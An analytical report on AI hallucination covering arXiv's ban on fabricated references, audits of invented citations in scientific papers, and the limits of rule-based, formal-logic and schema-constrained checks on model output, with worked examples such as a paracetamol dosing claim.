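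Some coverage made arXiv's ban sound wider than it is. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes it as covering biased content, errors and misleading content in general. That wording comes from arXiv's older policy, which makes authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. The new penalty requires more specific proof.

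That proof is also missing for a misattributed reference, because the author may have read the cited paper and misunderstood it. This exception could become more important. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from research tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Tay found that these tools almost never invent a paper. The remaining errors are small mistakes in bibliographic details and real papers cited for claims they do not support. An author who switches to such a tool is much less likely to be banned but may still misreport the literature.

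arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each case and authors can appeal. The terms of return may be softer than Dietterich's announcement suggested. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, that "in a number of cases" they will need to submit peer-reviewed work, and that after three such papers there is typically no further restriction.

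All co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share the blame. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration. Sigurðsson described the policy as enforcement of existing rules, and Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been issuing penalties but had no standard ones for this kind of misuse.

Research integrity specialists mostly welcomed the ban. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin told Times Higher Education that "we have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". She saw the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell authorship of papers. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, objected in Nature that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this doesn't justify letting them post on arXiv. That seems right, but the ban could still improve arXiv without improving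 the scientific literature as a whole.

### Honesty and quality in the developers' documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, but neither document lists hallucination among the outputs a model must never produce.

The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec reserves its absolute limits for things like sexual content involving minors and addresses false statements elsewhere. Its rule against lying covers intentionally untrue statements, but a model can fill a gap in its knowledge without intending to mislead. The rule against factual errors is in a part about doing good work, alongside errors of reasoning and formatting, and a fabricated reference would break it in much the same way as a wrong sum. OpenAI still treats such mistakes as potentially dangerous. The document lists "execution errors" among its general risks, with an incorrect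 dose of medication as one example.

The Model Spec also ranks possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Abstention therefore ranks above every wrong answer, as it does under any scoring rule with a penalty *L* above zero. But the ranking doesn't specify how much better each reply is than the next, so it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it states a dose.

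Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists a few hard constraints that no instruction can override, such as never helping to make biological weapons. Honesty is not one of them, but Anthropic writes that it is close to being one. Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive, and it should be calibrated and open about how confident it is. A hallucination is poorly calibrated because the answer sounds more certain than the model's knowledge warrants.

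Both companies therefore treat hallucination as a failure of quality or honesty. I would not call this mere wording.

A company can build a filter for a forbidden category and count every output that gets past it as a violation. To meet a standard of honesty or quality, the company trains the model and judges success by error rates on tests. Neither document gives any remedy to a user who receives false dosage information.

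### How many fabricated references get through

Fabricated references are the easiest hallucinations to count, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN and a one-in-ten sample of PubMed Central, an archive of medical and life science journal articles.

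The supplement, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describes how the team looked for each title:

1. A program searched for the title in an index built from two large catalogues of papers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and tolerated small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. The model GPT-4o-mini removed news articles and other non-academic items from the remainder and corrected titles that software had misread. After another search, 1.54% of references were still unmatched.
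3. The team looked for those in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the paper itself turned up or if at least three records cited the title. One record was not enough, because a fabricated title can enter Google Scholar through the very paper that invented it.

Some real references still failed all three steps, often because no catalogue had indexed them. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not call any single unmatched reference fabricated. The unmatched rate had been stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took November 2022 as the baseline. The excess over that baseline in month *t*, adjusted for the journals and other venues that the references name, is their estimate ε of the fabricated share. Multiplying it by the number of references in the month, *R*, gives the number of fabricated ones:

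*N(t)* = *R(t)* × ε*(t)*.

| Source of papers | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references, with the last months projected along an exponential curve. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the final digits mean little. The method misses references that attach false details to a real title and skips the 18.2% of references that have no title. Both omissions lower the estimate. However, the method would also count as fabrication anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022, such as slow indexing of new papers. The timing is evidence against that being the main explanation, and so is the finding that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing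 had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44).

The fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore look respectable, and a moderator who watches for obvious junk will miss them. The psychologist Brian Nosek remarked in Nature that he has informal evidence that a few people produce much of the low-quality AI material. Despite the apparent tension, both could be true if a few people write most of the junk while many others each miss one bad reference.

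Existing checks stopped few of these references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, the share of references that were fabricated had reached 2.2% in rejected manuscripts, far above the share in accepted ones, yet an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references passed moderation. Moderators were not auditing reference lists, so they caught the rest by accident. The estimate predates the one-year ban.

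Journals did no better. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Peer reviewers and editors had presumably read these papers, and any of them could have searched for a cited title. Rates of fabricated references were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, but a journal's influence made no consistent difference between those extremes.

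A second audit found far fewer cases. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) scanned 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. ThePrint reports that they identified 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

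Topaz and colleagues' total is about one reference in 24,000, while the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about one in 370. Part of the gap comes from averaging over three years, including 2023, when fabrication was rare. The main reason is probably the design of the *Lancet* audit, which, according to Practical Neurology, excluded references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper will often lack one. Topaz and colleagues also estimated how many of their flags were right, but not how many fabrications they missed. Their 4,046 cases are best read as a minimum, made up of individual references that someone could act on. The larger estimate is closer to the true scale but doesn't identify which references are fabricated.

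Few people have acted even on the named cases. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remain in the literature without correction.

### Policing the ban at scale

In Times Higher Education, Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised the main practical objection to arXiv's ban. Staff would have to judge thousands of cases a year and answer the appeals if arXiv pursued every offending paper, but pursuing only a few would leave authors at so little risk that the ban would hardly deter them.

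Authors uploaded about 40,000 papers to arXiv in September 2026, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet that summarised a report in *Nature*. If 3.6% of them contained a few fabricated references, as the audit's figures for 2025 suggest, about 1,400 of that month's papers would be affected. The same article reports that arXiv banned a group of authors in May for hallucinated references, but not how many.

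Software could search the reference lists, and looking up a title or identifier is cheap. The difficulty is that genuine references vastly outnumber fabricated ones. Suppose that 0.3% of references are fabricated, which is between the estimates for arXiv and PubMed Central. Suppose also that a checker flags 99% of fabricated references (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 references:

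- 300 are fabricated, and the checker flags 297 of them.
- 99,700 are genuine, and the checker flags 997 of them.

Only 297 of the checker's 1,294 alarms (23%) are correct, even though it sounds 99% accurate.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues had the same problem. Before the Google Scholar search, their program had failed to match 1.54% of references. With 0.3% of all references fabricated, at most about a fifth of the unmatched ones could have been fabricated, which is one reason they measured an excess and did not accuse anyone.

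The share of correct alarms depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common fabrication is among the papers checked. The table keeps the sensitivity at 99% and compares the 0.3% above with the 2.2% found in manuscripts that arXiv rejected.

| Genuine references wrongly flagged | Correct alarms if 0.3% are fabricated | Correct alarms if 2.2% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 96% |
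| 0.03% | 91% | 99% |

A checker therefore does much better on manuscripts that already look suspicious for other reasons. But the benefit is limited, because most fabricated references are in papers that look sound.

For a ban, the number of wrongly accused papers matters more than the number of wrongly flagged references. The arXiv papers in the audit averaged about 30 references. If each genuine reference independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, an honest paper with 30 references has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. At 40,000 papers a month, that would put roughly 10,000 honest papers under suspicion. In practice, false alarms would cluster in papers that cite, say, old Russian journals, so fewer papers would be affected, but the same authors would come under suspicion repeatedly.

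A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 23% to about 97%. But two catalogues are not independent, because a conference paper missing from one is often missing from the other. A person therefore has to check the alarms, and arXiv's standard of "incontrovertible" evidence in effect requires this too. Its nearly 300 volunteer moderators already handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day, according to 澎湃新闻, and almost 4,000 were waiting for release in October. Dietterich said that arXiv was testing screening tools based on language models but was far from using them.

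In the meantime, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month since 1 October 2026. This rule is much easier to enforce because finding a breach only takes counting, although Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns to submit. The limit also delays good papers, as Sigurðsson admitted, and it did not immediately reduce submissions. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). It is still unknown whether the ban has reduced fabricated references, since the data in both audits end before May 2026.

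## Why can fixed rules not tell a true claim from a false one?

A rule-based checker is a program that accepts or rejects output by fixed tests such as keywords, patterns, ranges or table lookups. It tests only properties of the text, such as which words and numbers it contains, but whether a claim is true also depends on the world. When a national guideline drops a drug, the sentence "guidelines recommend this drug" becomes false, but a program that checks only the sentence must return the same result before and after the change. By contrast, a program can enforce arXiv's limit of two submissions a month because the submission log shows every breach.

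A rule can still tell true claims from false ones indirectly if someone has checked the facts and written them into it. How well this works depends on how many facts that person included.

### One dose and four errors

The sentence "Healthy adults can take up to 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours" agrees with British guidance on the painkiller (called acetaminophen in the US). The National Health Service (NHS) page *Paracetamol for adults* sets the limit at eight 500 mg tablets or four 1 g tablets in 24 hours, which is 4 g either way. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the same maximum.

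Four changes to the sentence each introduce an error. The first version has an absurd number, 400 g, and the second a plausible but wrong one, 6 g. The third keeps the 4 g but applies it to "adults who weigh 30 kg". This is wrong because NHS Fife recommends a smaller dose below 50 kg, and NHS Shropshire, Telford and Wrekin's *Paracetamol oral prescribing guideline* (2022) has a separate adjustment for adults of 33 kg or less. The fourth keeps the original sentence but adds "as Hallam and Reyes (2021) showed in a trial", although no such trial exists.

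Suppose a developer runs each version through four simple rules:

- The keyword filter blocks phrases common in health fraud, such as "miracle cure".
- The pattern match requires a number, a unit of mass and a period of time.
- The range check accepts any daily dose of a painkiller from 0.01 g to 10 g.
- The drug table lists 4 g as the adult maximum for paracetamol, and the program rejects any other figure.

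| Version | Keyword filter | Pattern match | Range check | Drug table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (true) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 400 g | Passes | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| 6 g | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Adults who weigh 30 kg | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Invented trial | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The keyword filter catches nothing, for the same reason that the keyword library in China's GB/T 45654-2025 is little help against scientific error. The pattern match does no better, and if it also required a citation, it would reject the true sentence and accept only the one with the invented trial.

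The developer could make the range check catch 6 g by lowering its upper limit to 4 g. But they would have to look up the limit for paracetamol first, and the new limit would be wrong for other painkillers, so the check would need a drug table with the right limit for each drug.

The drug table misses the third error because it has no column for weight, and the fourth because it has no entries for trials. The developer can add a column and look the trial up in a catalogue of papers. Each addition catches the kind of error the developer anticipated.

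### Why more rules do not close the gap

The same claim can be worded in many ways. The adult limit of 4 g of paracetamol a day can also be written as 4,000 mg, two 500 mg tablets four times a day, or 80 ml of the weaker of two liquids that the NHS describes. The same 80 ml of the stronger liquid contains 8 g. "Up to eight tablets a day" is correct for 500 mg tablets but twice the limit for 1 g tablets. A program therefore has to work out what quantity a phrase refers to before checking it. It also has to work out whether the sentence asserts or denies the claim. A rule that blocks "6 g" near "paracetamol" would block the useful warning "It is a myth that adults can take 6 g of paracetamol a day".

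Medical claims also come with conditions and exceptions. The word "healthy" in the example stands for a list of them. The NHS warns that paracetamol may not suit people who have a kidney or liver condition or who depend on alcohol, and advises against taking it with other medicines that contain paracetamol. A table that allowed for ten such yes-or-no conditions could need up to 1,024 entries for a single drug.

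No table lists every fact, so its user has to decide whether to treat a missing entry as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption). The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, where a 3:15 train that isn't listed doesn't run.

Neither assumption works well for a table of drug interactions. Under the closed-world assumption, the checker rejects a correct warning about an interaction that nobody has entered yet. Worse, it approves the claim that the two drugs do not interact. Under the open-world assumption, the checker avoids both mistakes, but it labels both a real interaction missing from the table and an invented one "unknown". The operator must then either block all unknown claims, including true ones, or allow them all, including fabricated ones.

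Entries also go out of date. The NHS last reviewed its paracetamol page in March 2026 and plans to review it again in March 2029, so a developer who copies the dose today may not learn for years that it needs checking. A rule also cannot simply reject entries past their review date. NHS Fife's leaflet was due for review in March 2026, but it stays in force until the board publishes the next version.

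Updating the table cannot help with new findings, because a discovery that nobody has recorded is missing from every table, just as a fabrication is. In the early 1980s, a closed-world check would have rejected Marshall and Warren's finding linking a bacterium to ulcers. Tables handle the newest results worst, and those are often the results people want from a research assistant.

### Checking an answer by logic

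Some checkers handle conditions much better than a table does. They translate a written policy and a model's answer into formal statements, then test whether the statements are consistent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered one such checker, Automated Reasoning checks, to all customers since August 2025.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how they work:

1. The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. The service extracts variables and if-then rules from it, and the customer can correct them.
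2. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises, which are the facts of the case, and claims.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, tests each claim against the rules.

In AWS's example, a rule gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months. An employee says they are full-time and have worked for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that they are eligible. The rule and the employee's statements cannot all be true if the employee is not eligible, so the chatbot's claim follows from them and the verdict is VALID.

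Suppose a hospital wrote a policy of two rules for paracetamol:

- If a healthy adult weighs at least 50 kg, the maximum is 4 g.
- If an adult weighs less than 50 kg, the maximum is below 4 g.

If the translation was correct, the service would give these verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises prove the claim | Healthy adults who weigh 70 kg can take up to 4 g |
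| INVALID | They prove the opposite | Healthy adults can take up to 6 g |
| SATISFIABLE | They leave the claim open | Healthy adults can take up to 4 g |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | Since the limit for a 40 kg adult is 4 g, another tablet is safe |

Other verdicts apply to text that is too complex, that the policy's variables do not cover, or that the language models translated in different ways.

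The two rules catch 400 g, 6 g and the 30 kg adults, but they do not confirm the original sentence, because a healthy adult might weigh 45 kg. This is pedantic but correct. To help the customer fix it, the service supplies one case in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. SATISFIABLE is in effect the open-world answer, meaning that the policy does not settle whether the claim is true.

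The invented trial still gets through because the policy has no variable for trials. If the answer specified a weight of 70 kg and cited Hallam and Reyes, the verdict on the dose would be VALID. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns customers about this with the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to excuse late homework. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the checks may return VALID for the student's claim. The service should list the untranslated words, and AWS advises customers to treat them as a warning. The checks only report findings, so the customer's own software has to handle any blocking.

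### Errors in the translation and in the policy

AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound, which means that any wrong verdict comes from an error in the translation or the policy.

The translation depends partly on how the customer describes each variable. If the description of "tenureMonths" says only "how long the employee has worked", the language models may fail to convert "2 years" into 24 months. By default, AWS gives a definite verdict only when its translations agree.

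Agreement between translators is weaker protection if they share a bias, such as a tendency to make false statements true. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning, altered each to make it false, and had eight systems translate both versions into formal logic. The four systems built for this task often turned the false steps into provable statements. In one case, the translator declared *x* to be a whole number, so the premise 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5 could never hold, and in logic anything follows from a premise that cannot hold. General-purpose models made this kind of error much less often. The study covers only mathematics, but the equivalent in medicine would be a translator that replaced 6 g with the familiar 4 g, so that the solver proved a different claim from the one in the text.

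*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) provides evidence closer to written policies, though it did not test Amazon's product. A language model translated each of 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver compared the two logical versions. Before any repair, the versions matched for only 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. A mismatch means that at least one of the three translations changed the meaning, though not necessarily the first.

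The best repair method raised the match rate to 85–95%. But two versions can match and still be wrong, for instance if both omit the same condition. A separate language model that compared the English texts still found that about 16% of the matching rules had changed in meaning. Patterns that were hard to repair included exceptions and numerical thresholds that depend on another variable, such as a maximum dose that depends on weight.

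The policy from which the rules are drawn can itself be unclear. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes applying the checks to Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence in the policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later section makes exceptions, including for people denied boarding. The automatic extraction turned both passages into rules without connecting them, so the checker marked a correct answer about denied boarding as IMPOSSIBLE. Other passages were ambiguous even to people. For example, the policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

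Requirements for medical-device software can also be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that finds these ambiguities by producing several formal versions of the same requirement and testing whether they are equivalent. If they are not, the requirement has more than one reading, and someone who knows the device has to choose between them.

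A clear policy can also be wrong. If a hospital uploads a leaflet with an outdated dose, the solver will prove that the outdated dose is VALID, because it checks whether a claim is faithful to the leaflet, not whether it is factually correct.

Even a claim that follows from a true policy can mislead. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out that people routinely read "if A, then B" as also meaning "if not A, then not B". "If you are over 65, do not take more than 4 g of paracetamol a day" follows from the general limit, but it suggests that younger people may take more. Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers would probably infer from a claim, then checking those inferences too. They concede that the model might invent irrelevant ones.

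### What "99% accuracy" means

AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives the company's main figure in its title but does not explain how AWS measured it. A shorter notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gives the figure as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS still advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026).

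An and colleagues report a similar figure, but for something narrower. They ran the checks three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. About two thirds of the answers were correct. Nobody had corrected the extracted policies by hand.

| | Correct answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict VALID | 169 | 10 |
| Any other result | 962 | 548 |

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals:

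1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

This measure rewards abstention, as they acknowledge, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The checks approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%. About 42% of all their decisions were right. Of their 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. If the advertised 99% is this soundness figure, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a poor description of it.

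An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm in finance or healthcare than a missed one, since a person can still review an answer that the checks did not approve. This is reasonable up to a point. Under the earlier scoring rule, with a penalty *L* for each wrong approval, the checks would score 169 − 10*L*. That is below zero once *L* exceeds about 17, and a hospital with a higher penalty would do better to approve nothing automatically.

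Two steps improve the results. The first is to have people correct the policy. Several hours of this work on Ryanair's policy reduced wrong approvals from two to none in 62 tests and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%, but the sample is small and the team had run some of the same tests while correcting the policy. The second step is to have a language model revise the answer using the solver's feedback. On real business policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%, although this measures only whether answers passed the same checks that guided the revisions.

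An and colleagues also concede that they made the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a conclusion, and that real models may make different mistakes. Outside tests could help, but one by the consultancy tecRacer, reported in *The cure?* (2025), is too small to measure accuracy. It used an invented insurer that covers damage by mythical creatures and caps claims at 50 zombies. The product marked the answer that 51 zombies were not covered as VALID in one run and ambiguous in another. tecRacer attributed the difference to the randomness of language models, but the printed questions use "hold" in the first run and "held" in the second, so the wording may have caused it. Either cause would be a problem for a customer who bought the product for its consistency.

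### Where fixed rules are decisive

A plain rule without a language model does not have this problem. It returns the same result for the same text every time, and an auditor can trace each rejection to a line of code or a table entry. It also needs almost no compute, whereas Amazon's checks use three language-model calls and take 5 to 15 seconds on average.

Rules can settle whether an answer is correct when the set of correct answers is closed. A hospital decides which drugs are on its approved list, so a drug that isn't on the list is not approved, and the closed-world assumption is true. Rules can also check permitted units, sums, and whether a day's prescribed doses add up to more than a fixed limit. Schemas for structured output and rules that exclude chemically impossible molecules also rely on closed sets.

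Formal rules can also beat language models at combining conditions. An and colleagues give the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. The normal fee is $37.50, and a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing charge and 10% tax bring it to $35.75. A chatbot answers that the visitor cannot afford it, and two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged that answer correct. The solver found that the visitor can afford it by buying $15 of park credit for $9. Using credit cuts the discount to 25%, but the total still falls to $35.34. These are old models, and a current one might well find the same solution, but the solver's result comes with figures that anyone can check.

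*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses symbolic rules for constraints that a program can check, and combines them with language-processing models for open-ended text, where unsupported claims can take any form.

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, gives rules a similar role. It sets requirements at three levels, the third being the strictest. A Japanese translation of one chapter, *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, covers hallucinations. At level 1, a system must estimate how reliable its answers are. At level 2, it must block an answer or substitute a fallback message when that estimate is too low. Rules appear at level 3, where requirement 7.2.4 calls for additional, independent verification of answers that the operator's policy classes as high-risk.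 The methods it lists are deterministic rule-based validation, comparison with trusted sources, fact-checking tools and review by separate models.

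## What does a structured output guarantee, and how can its fields be checked?

A record's format is one of the closed sets that fixed rules can check decisively. Structured output is output in fixed, named fields instead of free prose. Most systems write it in JSON, which gives each field a name and a value, such as `"melting_point_c": 135`. A schema formally describes which fields the output must have and what type of value each may hold. Software can reject any record that breaks the schema, and it can also stop a model from producing one.

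### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema:

1. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, often in the form of a finite-state machine, which lists every position in a record and the characters that may come next.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as it always does.
3. The decoder masks the tokens that the grammar rules out at the current position, by setting their probability to zero.
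4. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, picks a token and moves to the next position.

The last three steps repeat until the record is complete. If the model gave the allowed tokens a total probability of *p(A)*, then an allowed token *t* ends up with the probability

*q(t)* = *p(t)* / *p(A)*.

This procedure doesn't check whether a value is true, and it can even turn an abstention into a hallucination. Suppose a model is filling in the melting point of an obscure compound. It assigns a probability of 60% to `null`, JSON's marker for a missing value, 20% to the correct figure of 135, 12% to 153 and 8% to 143 (treating each number as one token). If the schema accepts only numbers, the decoder masks `null` and divides the other probabilities by 0.4. This raises the chance of a wrong number from 20% to 50%. A developer can avoid this by letting the field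 hold `null`.

Constrained decoding adds little time. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) timed two programs that do it. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that the method reduced generation speed by 5% to 21%.

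A structured output is guaranteed to have the form its schema specifies. The schema can also restrict some values, for example to a fixed list of units, but without such a restriction, a record that gives the melting point of aspirin as 9,000 °C is valid.

### Valid records with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between form and content. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and the answer was always in the text. The material came from Wikipedia passages (5,000 records), scanned documents (209) and meeting transcripts (115). The models received the scans and the meetings as text as well, so the test did not depend on how well they see or hear. The main measure is

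value accuracy = fields that exactly match the reference answer / all fields in the reference answer.

Every model produced valid JSON that fitted the schema more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The best value accuracy was 83.0% on Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 almost always followed the schema, but only 48.6% of its records were correct in every field.

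In one meeting, the participants agreed on a target market aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". The field has the right name and type and a believable value, so only someone who checks the transcript will notice the error.

The scoring is strict. A model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American" gets no credit for the field, a correct list in the wrong order loses most of its marks, and every field of an invalid record counts as wrong. Singh and colleagues also report a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. It raises GPT-5.4 from 79.8% to 86.9% overall, and the best model on the transcripts from 23.7% to 46.4%, so part of the shortfall is due to wording. They tested the models with reasoning switched off where possible, and the leading developers have since released several newer models, so current systems would probably do better.

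Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* found several models above 90% when they extracted a few kinds of entity from genetics papers already known to contain them. The 80.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in any particular application. Across tasks, though, a high rate of valid records is weak evidence of how many values are right.

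### What enforcement does to the content

In their main test, Singh and colleagues put the schema only in the prompt. They then reran the meeting transcripts on three models with the provider enforcing the schema. The last column below shows accuracy within valid records, calculated by dividing value accuracy by the share of valid records.

| Model | Valid records | Value accuracy | Value accuracy within valid records |
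|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Value accuracy changed because the number of valid records changed. Accuracy within valid records hardly moved, so enforcement seems to have had no real effect on their content. Oddly, enforcement did not bring validity to 100%, and it lowered validity for GPT-5.4. The benchmark capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which may explain some of the failures, since a record that stops halfway is invalid regardless of how the decoder chose its tokens.

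Enforcement improves content when a model has the right value but writes it in the wrong form. Chavan tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Enforcement raised the share of valid records to 100% for every model, from between 79% and 100% without it. Two of the models had written prices from a shop receipt as text ("4.98" in quotation marks, or with a dollar sign) where the schema required a number, and enforcement raised their score on that task from zero to 100%. Llama 3.2 1B's average content accuracy across all the tasks rose from 77% to 99%.

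The same study has examples of errors that enforcement can't repair. One task required two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, but its output was still valid because the schema accepted a list with one item. Llama 3.2 1B produced both actions under XGrammar, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the field was there. The study's averages are rough because it used 14 hand-made tasks, each worth about seven percentage points of validity.

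Enforcing a schema does little if the model already writes valid records. Verma tested this on tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B produced valid calls every time without enforcement, and adding it did not change the share of correct calls. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%.

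Enforcing a schema can do harm when a model needs to work something out before it answers. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested each of three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 short puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The enforced schema had room for the answer but not for working.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid records | 61.5% | 100.0% |
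| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers in a valid record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answers in a valid record | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The third row matters when a program reads the output, and it hardly changed because many of the lost correct answers had been in records that the program couldn't have read anyway. The fourth row is more worrying. An operator can at least see from a malformed record that something went wrong, and enforcement removed that sign without correcting the answer.

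Verma found a similar loss in school mathematics. Asking for JSON in the prompt made little difference to three models. With JSON enforced, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2. Ray's remedy is to let the model reason freely and put the answer into a record afterwards. In a small trial with four models, this raised the share of correct answers from 26.8% under the answer-only schema to 40.7%.

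In Ray's most striking result, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All of its entries were valid with or without enforcement, so a calendar program would have accepted them, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. The task is mostly copying, so a lack of room to reason doesn't explain the drop. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only mistake was the duration. For example, a request for 30 minutes became a 180-minute meeting. Because nearly all the failures involved one field, the cause may be how this model and decoder handled that field, and it would be rash to expect the same loss elsewhere.

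When a schema is very large, enforcement can fail to produce even a valid record. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) had six models extract data from 35 PDF documents. The models produced valid records in 107 of 210 attempts with the schema in the prompt, but in only 77 of 210 with the providers' own enforcement. Providers support only some schema features and may refuse schemas that are too large or too deeply nested. All three providers rejected the schema for CVs outright, which accounts for 26 of the 30 lost records. No model produced a valid record in either mode for the company financial report schema, which has 369 fields.

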